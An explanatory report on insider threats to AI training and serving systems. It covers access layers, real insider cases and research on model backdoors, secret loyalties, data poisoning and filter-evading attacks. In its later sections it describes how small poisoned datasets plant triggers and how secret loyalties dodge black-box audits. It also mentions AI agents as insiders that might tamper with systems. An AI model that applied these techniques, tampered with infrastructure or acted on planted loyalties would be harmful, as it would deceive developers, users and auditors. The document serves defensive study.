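# Insider threats from administrators with root access to AI training and serving systems

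## Who holds root access to AI systems, and what does it let them do?

Root access is the highest level of control over a computer's operating system, and it lets a person read or change any file, process or setting on the machine. Every organisation that runs servers gives this access to some of its staff, because somebody has to install updates and restart crashed jobs. An insider threat is the danger that a person with authorised access will use it to do harm, or that somebody else will do so by posing as that person.

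A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who can read those files can copy the model, and anyone who can write to them can replace it. Many of the rules on a model's use also depend on software, such as usage monitors, release approvals and counts of the computing a training run uses, and administrators control the machines this software runs on.

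### From training cluster to serving machine

A model starts as code and data on a training cluster, a group of servers that work together on one job. *Becoming the trainer*, a study by Hawkins for IBM's security-testing team X-Force Red, divides a training environment into four parts. Engineers launch experiments from notebooks, which are documents that contain runnable code and sometimes passwords to other services. The code runs on cloud machines, which may hold more credentials and a copy of the training code. The results, including the weights, go to artifact storage, and a model registry tracks which versions may go into production. The study draws on work for IBM's corporate clients. The companies that train the most capable models run far larger clusters, but they also need somewhere to run code and save checkpoints (copies of the weights made during or after training), and some record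 of which version to release.

The developer's own infrastructure engineers normally administer these systems. They have root on the machines that run training jobs, or can grant it to themselves, and they manage the accounts that can access the storage. Weights can also end up outside the cluster. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, but expected them to confine weights to data centres.

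When a developer releases a model, it copies the weights to the machines that answer users' requests, and those machines often belong to another company. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it distributed the weights of its proprietary models only to its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Anthropic sells its Claude models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In a November 2025 LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka inferred from the regions where those clouds offer Claude that copies of the weights sit in many of the three companies' ordinary data centres. That is plausible, but a cloud can forward requests from one region to another, so offering Claude in a region does not prove that the region has a copy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information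 security officer, replied that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

Each outside copy brings in people the developer did not hire. The cloud provider's staff maintain the servers, and technicians work on them by hand. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), allows only employees and contractors with a business need onto its data-centre floors. According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, they must pass two-factor authentication at least twice, and the company logs its employees' access. The outsiders also include the suppliers that build the servers and chips, write the low-level software inside them and keep issuing updates after delivery.

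### The layers of a server

A server runs several layers of software, and different people may control each layer. The top layer is the application, which might be a training job, the program that serves a model, or governance software. It runs on an operating system, which in the cloud usually runs inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares one physical server with others. Software called the hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines and normally controls them. The host is the physical server, together with the operating system and hypervisor that run directly on it. Some customers rent a whole server without the provider's hypervisor, an arrangement called bare metal, which AWS (2024) offers alongside its virtual machines. Those customers' engineers can then have root on the host.

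Firmware is low-level software stored in hardware components that runs before or beneath the operating system. Most servers also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to restart and repair machines remotely. Server manufacturer Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) mentions firmware upgrades and remote debugging as everyday tasks. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, noted when it issued guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) that the controller works even when the server is shut down. The guidance, quoted in iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*, adds that the controller's firmware has access to all of the server's resources and runs outside the operating system's control. The NSA warned that an intruder who takes over the controller can therefore run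 the server remotely while bypassing ordinary security tools.

Control of a lower layer normally gives control of those above it, because the upper layers get their memory, storage and start-up code from below. A program that checks whether a file is intact must read the file through the operating system, and the operating system in a virtual machine has only the memory and disks that the hypervisor assigns to it. Someone with root on the host can therefore read a virtual machine's memory, including any weights loaded there, without an account inside it. Someone who controls the firmware can alter the host's operating system as it starts. But root inside one virtual machine gives no control over the host unless the hypervisor is flawed or misconfigured.

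Engineers have tried to break this rule in two ways. One is the trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to stop even the host's administrator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. The other is to remove the administrator's login. AWS states that no person or system can log in to a host or read a customer's memory on its Nitro System, the platform for its current virtual machines, and that staff do maintenance through a limited set of logged commands. In its slides, AWS (2026) extends the claim to AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run models.

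AWS reports that the security consultancy NCC Group assessed a list of claims about this design, including that no employee of the cloud provider can deploy code directly onto hosts. A reply to Habryka quotes NCC Group as finding "no gaps" that would compromise these claims. This is better evidence than a vendor's assurance, but it covers only one provider, and AWS's engineers still write the hypervisor and its updates. The design also leaves the customer's own administrators as powerful as before. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* treats them as a separate problem and suggests that customers with highly sensitive data consider keeping their own staff out of the virtual machine as well.

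### Five levels of access

An administrator's power depends on which layer they control. The table lists five layers for a server without special hardware isolation.

| Level of access | Usual holders | What they can read | What they can change | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root inside one virtual machine | The developer's infrastructure engineers | Everything in that machine, including loaded weights, training data, users' requests and stored credentials | Its files and programs, including governance software that runs there and any checkpoints it has permission to overwrite | Jobs and monitors on that machine |
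| Root on the host | The cloud provider's staff, where the provider allows such logins; the developer's engineers on bare metal | The memory and unencrypted disks of every virtual machine on the server | Those machines' memory, disks and start-up software, and the host's own logs | Any virtual machine on the server |
| Control of firmware or the management controller | Hardware administrators at whichever company runs the server | Potentially all of the server's memory and storage | Start-up software, security settings and data on attached disks | The whole server, remotely |
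| Hands on the hardware | Data-centre technicians and contractors | Unencrypted disks; with special equipment, traffic between processor and memory | Components, cabling and firmware chips | Power, cooling and network connections |
| Influence over a supplier | Staff of chip, server and software makers, and anyone who can put pressure on them | Whatever the altered part or program can reach once it is in use | Hardware, firmware or updates before the customer receives them | Deliveries and updates, and any server that carries a planted fault |

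Two of the security settings in the third row are meant to catch tampering. Secure Boot blocks start-up software that lacks an approved signature, and the trusted platform module is a chip that can record which software started. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* reports, based on the US guidance, that someone who abuses a management controller may be able to disable both and spread malicious software to other machines on the network.

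The rows are ordered from the top of the server down, not by severity of harm. An engineer with root inside the right virtual machine can copy or alter a model without access to the layers below, because the weights must be readable there for the model to run, while a technician who steals a disk may get only encrypted data. The lower layers mainly add reach and persistence. Root on a host covers every virtual machine on it, a firmware change can survive reinstalling the operating system, and a supplier can affect thousands of servers across many companies.

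Developers split a large model across many chips, often in several servers, so one host may hold only a fragment of the weights while the checkpoint storage holds all of them. An account that can read or overwrite that storage may be more useful to an attacker than root on any single machine in the cluster.

### Stealing a model, changing it and stopping it

Security specialists sort the possible harms by whether an attacker breaches confidentiality, integrity or availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of each. Stealing model weights breaches confidentiality, which means that secret information stays secret. Putting a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, breaches integrity, which means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted. Flooding a data centre with traffic breaches availability, which means that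 systems keep working. An administrator can breach availability more simply, for example by halting a training run or deleting its checkpoints.

Theft of model weights has had the most attention. According to RAND, the research institute whose 2024 report set out security levels for protecting weights, whoever takes them has a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a thief can retrain the model to remove its safety measures and run it outside the developer's safeguards. The developer's own copy still works as before. The thief also has to get very large files out of the building or the network, which defenders can restrict. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a model AI laboratory whose controls include limits on how fast employees'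 devices can send data out.

Those limits don't stop someone who modifies a model in place, because no large file has to leave. The people harmed are those who keep relying on the altered model, possibly for months. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect developers to notice crude damage to the weights, because performance drops sharply compared with earlier checkpoints, and worry more about an attacker who substitutes a complete model trained elsewhere. Their definition of integrity also covers the infrastructure around the model, so an administrator who disables a usage monitor has committed an integrity attack even if the weights are unchanged.

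The likely culprits also differ between tampering and theft. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that financially motivated criminals would bother to alter a model, since theft and ransomware pay better. They consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They also found no framework for protecting model integrity like the one RAND drew up for theft, a claim that is easier to check than their judgements about attackers.

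### Who counts as an insider

According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), official US definitions of insider risk require authorised access and an action that does harm, whether or not the person intends the harm. For administrators of AI systems, four cases need to be distinguished because different precautions work against them.

The simplest insider threat is a malicious employee or contractor who acts alone, out of grievance, ideology or greed. A second kind of insider works for someone else, after being recruited or threatened. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes attempts to recruit staff at AI companies and a related scheme in which applicants use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote IT jobs. Background checks may catch the false applicant, but they do little when someone threatens an honest engineer five years into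 the job. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask whether a company offers a confidential channel to employees who think someone is targeting them.

An executive with no account on any server may still be able to give orders to the people who have one. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that follows. A rule that two people must approve an action gives much less protection if both report to the person who wants it done.

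The last case is an outsider with a stolen administrator account. The server treats this person as the administrator, so they have all the account's technical powers, though they lack an employee's knowledge of the company. All the attack scenarios in Hawkins depend on valid credentials, which intruders commonly find in shared files or obtain by deceiving staff.

Companies and their critics disagree about who counts as an "insider". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, promised protection against insiders who had no access to systems that process model weights (quoted by Habryka). It excluded insiders who had such access, or could request it, from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. This exclusion covers anyone with root on a training or serving machine. Delaney and colleagues record that in February 2026 Anthropic still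 described sophisticated insiders as out of scope and said that defending against them would take more security investment than it had yet achieved.

Habryka objected that employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not Anthropic's insiders in any ordinary sense. By his estimate, counting them would raise the excluded group from between 50 and 100 people to between 2,000 and 3,000. An Anthropic employee answered that the term meant people with authorised access to the weights, few of whom worked outside the company. Habryka was counting everyone who might reach the machines, physically or by logging in, whereas the employee was counting only those with permission. What a dishonest person could do depends on whether they can reach the machines, so it makes sense to treat cloud staff and technicians as insiders whoever employs them, although a design such as Nitro may leave many of them with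 little usable access.

Several papers from 2026 also count AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, as insiders. Developers now give agents credentials much like those of staff, and an agent with root access has the same technical powers as a human administrator with the same account. According to Delaney and colleagues, internal models often have access to training infrastructure, weights and security controls. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such a model meets both parts of the official definition, since it has authorised access and can do harm through error or by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Most insider-risk programmes, they add, still refer to "a person". Much of their evidence comes from staged tests, and they caution that a model may behave differently in ordinary use. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk that a model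 would tamper with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

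## What have insiders at AI companies done so far?

Most insiders publicly accused of harming an AI company were engineers or interns who mainly used the permissions that came with their jobs. In one case, the insider clearly used root access, and a Chinese court convicted him.

### Deleted data and disrupted training

An algorithm engineer, identified by Chinese prosecutors only by his surname, Wang, joined a Beijing technology company in 2024 and worked in the department that made short dramas with AI. According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), the company told that department three times in July and August 2024 to move its files to a new server cluster, after which its staff would lose access to the old one. Wang acknowledged the messages. On 3 September he logged in to the old cluster with his previous password, used the highest-level administrator rights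 to delete files belonging to the AI games department, and left work.

Maintenance staff noticed the deletion and stopped it 17 hours later. By then the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including training material collected over years and development files for its own models, which generated 3D objects from text and rendered images. The training system stopped working, and research halted while staff repaired the data.

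Wang said he had thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors found that he had promised to let an acquaintance run a model on the company's computers, and concluded that he deleted the files to make space for it. They said he wanted free computing power and had no particular wish to hurt the company. The damage was so large because he still had an account he should have lost, which gave him root access to another team's files. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, roughly $30,000. A higher court rejected his appeal.

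The facts are less settled at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. ByteDance told staff that Tian was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and that in June and July he had written and altered code to attack the training runs of a team research project, according to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*. The company also disputed rumours that it had lost more than ten million dollars, and said publicly that the interference had affected one research project in its commercial technology team but not official projects, online services or its large models.

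Tian denied the attack at the time. He blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

Tian has since admitted to the narrower act of shutting down a program another intern was running, so that other researchers could use the computing power. He called this tit for tat and said it was wrong, in an interview with Bloomberg that the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *挑战李飞飞* in October 2026. A court found that he had broken his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and took away all his wages.

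The two accounts describe different kinds of harm. Shutting down a colleague's job wastes time and computing power, but the colleague soon notices. Altered training code can produce a worse model for no obvious reason. 聯合新聞網 repeated a report that the project's results rose and fell unpredictably and that a ByteDance engineering team could not find out why. The court reportedly ruled that there was a breach of contract and awarded a sixteenth of the damages claimed, but that does not settle which account is right.

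### Changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, twice blamed employees for unapproved changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. In February users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and xAI reversed it.

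In May, Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X, even when users had asked about something else. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process for such changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

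xAI named nobody in either statement, and a company in this position has an interest in blaming one employee. Still, both changes altered how a released model behaved for its users, and whoever made them did not need to touch the weights. Users spotted the changes because the results were crude and public. A subtler edit to the prompt might have lasted longer.

### Stolen designs

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. His job was to develop software for the data centres where Google trains and runs AI models. Google therefore gave him access to confidential information about its hardware, its software platform and the models they supported, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

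Between May 2022 and spring 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of trade secrets to his personal Google Cloud account. They covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* does not list model weights among the trade secrets. During those months, Ding also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another.

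Google had software meant to catch confidential files leaving its network. Prosecutors alleged that Ding avoided it by changing the format of the material before he uploaded it, and that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China so that he seemed to be at work. According to the 2024 indictment, Google found the uploads at the end of December 2023, more than a year and a half after the first one. It searched the history of his network activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive.

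In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*), along with more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

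News reports from before August describe him as convicted of spying for China, but the surviving evidence indicates that he was an employee who stole for his own business.

xAI's lawsuit against its former engineer Xuechen Li concerns a similar kind of theft, but so far it consists of one side's claims. xAI alleges that Li downloaded confidential material about Grok and left for a competitor. SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk* adds that he allegedly deleted logs to hide what he had done. As in Ding's case, the claim is that an engineer took material his work had put within his reach.

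### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company's product team in July 2025, and OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept oral communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison.

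Prosecutors say security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room several times, although he had no permission to enter it, and on 5 October showed him looking behind the television. They say company security staff found a second, similar device later that day in a bag he had left unattended. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* describes these allegations from the criminal complaint.

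Prosecutors have since expanded the case. They first said the recorder was planted around 28 September, two days before it was discovered. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, they now claim to have found more than 160 hours of audio on Alfozan's laptop. They say the recordings come from dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also say that he used an internal AI tool to look up OpenAI's dealings with Saudi officials. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they claim that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested.

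Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argue that the government has produced no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence, and describe him as a tinkerer whose curiosity went too far. Prosecutors have not publicly shown that the Saudi government directed him or received any recording. A judge refused him bail in October but later released him on a $1 million bond (The National, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

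OpenAI said it had found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*. If the charges are true, an engineer with no reported administrator rights recorded the company's most senior discussions for weeks, which no restriction on server access would have prevented.

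### How much OpenAI's employees could read

The arrest led former employees to speak about older worries. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a syndicated report from November, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said some employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board, beginning before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

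OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains only some of its code and none of the model weights. The company and one of the five people said OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive research, which it used to keep largely on GitHub and Slack. In its reported reply, the company did not dispute that employees could read widely in the shared repository. The two sides mainly disagree about how much harm an employee could do with the repository's contents.

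An incident in July 2026 gives the complaint some support. According to NDTV's longer version of the same report, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach internal systems, including the shared repository. One of the sources said that in August the executive who now runs OpenAI's internal security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure.

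The sources are anonymous, and several of their criticisms concern other matters, such as the security of the environments where OpenAI tests its models. According to a New York Times report carried by DT Next, two employees warned executives about those tests and were told that the work had to go ahead quickly. The access the employees describe is also mostly read-only, which does not let anyone alter a model or delete its checkpoints.

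### Sabotage by administrators outside AI

Other industries have a longer record of administrators who turned on their employers. Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, resigned in February 2002 after a dispute over his pay. Days later, a program he had planted deleted files on more than a thousand of the firm's computers. He had also bought options that would pay out if the share price of the firm's parent company fell. A jury convicted him in 2006, and a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

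In a more recent case, Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh left the network company Cisco in April 2018. Five months later, he got into its systems on Amazon's cloud and deleted 456 virtual machines that ran its Webex Teams service. More than 16,000 customer accounts stopped working, some for two weeks, and Cisco spent about $2.4 million on repairs and refunds. Ramesh pleaded guilty in 2020 and received two years in prison.

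Both men fit a pattern described in *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University. The study examined 49 cases of sabotage by insiders in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. Most of the insiders had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, but fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked. A dismissal, dispute or other event at work had usually triggered the attack, and most of the insiders had already behaved in ways that worried people around them. Most organisations discovered the attack only when a system behaved oddly or stopped working.

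The sample is old and includes only cases that investigators or the press learned about, so its proportions may not hold for AI companies today. But Wang's case closely matches two of the findings, because he had lost the right to use the cluster and the company noticed when its system began to fail. He differs in motive, since nobody has reported that he held a grudge.

### What access the insiders had

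The table compares the AI cases. "None reported" in the third column means that the public accounts contain no mention of root access, though the person may still have had it.

| Case | Access used | Root access | Effect on a model | Standing of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Beijing company, 2024 | Leftover account on an old cluster | Yes | Deleted development files; no known alteration | Proven in court; appeal rejected |
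| Tian, ByteDance, 2024 | Intern's access to team computing | None reported | Disputed: ByteDance alleged altered training code, Tian admits stopping a job | Partly admitted; court found breach of contract |
| Grok's system prompt, xAI, 2025 | Ability to edit the prompt | None reported | Changed the model's instructions, twice; no sign of changed weights | Stated by xAI |
| Ding, Google, 2022–2023 | Engineer's right to read confidential files | None reported | None | Theft proven in court; Ding is appealing |
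| Li, xAI, 2025 | Engineer's access to company material | None reported | None | Alleged in a civil suit |
| Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Employee's access to the building and an internal AI tool | None reported | None | Alleged; he has pleaded not guilty |

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often administrators misuse root access, because AI companies do not publish how many people have it or for how long. SC Media repeats a claim from unnamed "industry reports" that insiders account for 60% of all data breaches. Even if that is correct, the figure covers all industries, and an AI company cannot use it to estimate the chance that one of its engineers will do harm.

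The public record also favors cases that are easy to notice. Wang's deletion halted a department's work, and thousands of people could read Grok's strange replies. A copied checkpoint or a small change to a model is less likely to be discovered. The table lists no case of an insider stealing or secretly altering weights, but that is only weak evidence that no insider has done so.

Even after discovering a case, a company may keep it private. ByteDance first left Tian's university to deal with him, and a person inside the company said it later sued because he kept denying what he had done. Prosecutors also choose which cases to publicise. Chinese prosecutors presented Wang's as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. American prosecutors called Ding's the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but seven months later the judge overturned the espionage part. Insiders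 may have been doing the same things for years before the authorities began to win such cases.

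## How could an administrator change a model?

An administrator who tampers with a model can either sabotage it or subvert it to serve somebody else. Banerjee and Aarne count lost accuracy, lost reliability and wasted computing power as sabotage. Developers have a fair chance of noticing sabotage because they already test for all three.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a way to estimate how visible sabotage through bad training data would be. It uses perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text. If ε is the corrupted share of the training data, the relative rise in perplexity is

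Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

where C and a vary with the model and the stage of training. The more data an attacker corrupts, the more the score rises. The study deliberately left out backdoors, which an attacker designs so that scores like this one stay normal.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne describe three kinds of subversion. They worry least about a general political slant, because it appears whenever someone asks the model about politics. A backdoor is harder to detect, because testers may never find its trigger, which could be a phrase or a date. The most serious kind is a secret loyalty, in which the model acts in someone's interests across many situations and may need no trigger.

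Researchers were planting backdoors in neural networks by 2017. Current work on language models largely follows *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models and then applied safety training. The backdoors survived, more often in larger models. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it, sometimes hid a backdoor instead of removing it. Anthropic researchers later detected these models with simple probes of their internal activity. Nobody has established whether probes would also work on a model trained to defeat them.

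*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody deliberately caused and that operators, users and auditors don't know about. The beneficiary, or principal, could be a state, a company or an executive. Loyalties differ in how often they become active and in how freely the model chooses its actions. A loyalty with a single trigger and a single fixed action is an ordinary backdoor.

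Secret loyalties became a research topic after *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) listed them among the ways a small group might use AI to seize power. Lamerton and Roger (2026) created the first experimental version in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts, including political violence, when a user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. The models were supposed to behave normally in all other conversations.

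The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the user's extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning them, without looking at the weights. Five standard techniques found nothing unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best result was 17%.

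The results may understate how well these audits work, because the loyalty appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those in training, so the auditors were sometimes looking for a behaviour the model rarely showed. A better-funded attacker could probably make the loyalty more reliable and so more useful, but that might also make it easier to trigger in a test. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that current models have the awareness and agency to plan their own actions in service of a broad loyalty, though they expect this to change soon.

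Several of these researchers, including Lamerton, Roger, Banerjee and Davidson, also co-wrote *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). The field is small, and outsiders have not yet checked much of its work.

### Training data

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller, usually private sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Poisoning means planting examples in the data for either stage so that the model learns something its developer did not intend.

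An administrator who can write to the training storage can poison pretraining data by adding files after the filter has run. Outsiders can also poison the data, by publishing web pages. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past its safety rules. But an outsider, unlike the administrator, cannot know whether a developer will collect the text or filter it out.

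A small number of poisoned files can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

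The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already indicated visibly broken text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens, which are the word fragments that models process.

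This experiment is good evidence that an attacker does not need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, at least for simple backdoors. Earlier researchers had assumed the opposite, which would make large models hard to poison. Anthropic, which took part in the study, said it was unclear whether the pattern would continue in larger models or for more harmful behaviour. It is also easier to teach a model to produce gibberish than, say, to write insecure code on command. In a smaller test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training.

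*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addressed that question in October with models built to work as agents at a computer's command line. At 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, a backdoor from pretraining survived clean post-training. The poisoned models scored like unpoisoned ones on standard benchmarks and produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. However, the poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter experiment. The result also depended on how the researchers wrote the poisoned documents, since a second design produced a much weaker backdoor.

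Filtering training data helps most against outsiders. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents and an attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker must publish 250,000. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen it. That argument is weaker against insiders. Banerjee and Aarne point out that staff may be able to read the filter's code and write examples that pass it, and that developers may check their private post-training data less strictly than text from the web.

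A small number of altered examples can also plant a backdoor during post-training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used 24,500 training examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Altering 2% of those refusals, or about 90 examples, made the attack work more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present. A later round of clean training on human preferences switched the backdoor off. Later training may therefore undo a change made by an administrator who can reach only one stage, so access to the last stage is a clear advantage.

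A developer could have another model read the training examples and flag suspicious ones. Lamerton and Roger tried this on random samples of 100 conversations. When 12.5% of the dataset was poisoned, seven conversations received the highest suspicion rating, and five of them were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, three received the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. These counts are small, but one confirmed example is enough to start an investigation.

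In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that reading the training data does not catch. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to give short answers to 52,000 ordinary prompts. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked like training data for brevity, such as "A software intermediary" in reply to a question about what an API is. Other models trained on this data, including models from different companies, still picked up the preference.

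The researchers gave a filtering model, GPT-5.1-mini, a full description of the attack, including its target. The model flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which the filters mistakenly flagged clean data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on the remaining examples, named Catholicism as its favourite religion 66% of the time, compared with 64% when the researchers had removed examples at random. Rewriting every answer with another model weakened the effect but did not reliably stop it.

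The attack's strength depended on how much of the data was poisoned, which was 100% in the main tests. Few outsiders could replace a whole post-training set, but an engineer who generates or stores one might be able to. The planted preference was mild and often easy to find. Direct questions exposed something odd in every evaluation of the models with a constant pro-Reagan preference, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. They were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

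Betley and colleagues introduced inductive backdoors in a 2025 study. They trained models on examples that were each harmless, and the models generalised from them to harmful behaviour. One model took on the persona of Adolf Hitler after training on a set of facts about him. According to Banerjee and Aarne, neither the trigger nor the behaviour has to appear in the training data, and they knew of no technique for detecting such attacks. Draganov and colleagues' filtering model caught every poisoned example in two of the datasets from Betley's study, but it had a description of the attack, which a real defender would probably lack.

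Most public experiments of this kind use models far smaller than the ones leading companies sell. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that those commercial models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters.

| Experiment | Stage poisoned | Largest model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, from scratch | Pretraining | 13 billion parameters | Gibberish only; post-training not tested |
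| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Post-training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, size undisclosed | An old commercial model |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining | 4 billion | Needed a much larger share of poison |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Post-training | 8 billion | Clean training afterwards removed it |
| Lamerton and Roger | Post-training | 32 billion | Loyalty unreliable in unfamiliar conversations |
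| Draganov and colleagues | Post-training | GPT-4.1, size undisclosed | Mild preferences; data almost entirely poisoned |

GPT-4.1 comes closest to frontier scale, but newer models have long overtaken it. The DeepSeek episode involved a leading model of its day but was a demonstration without a controlled comparison. None of these studies tested a pretraining backdoor in a frontier-scale model.

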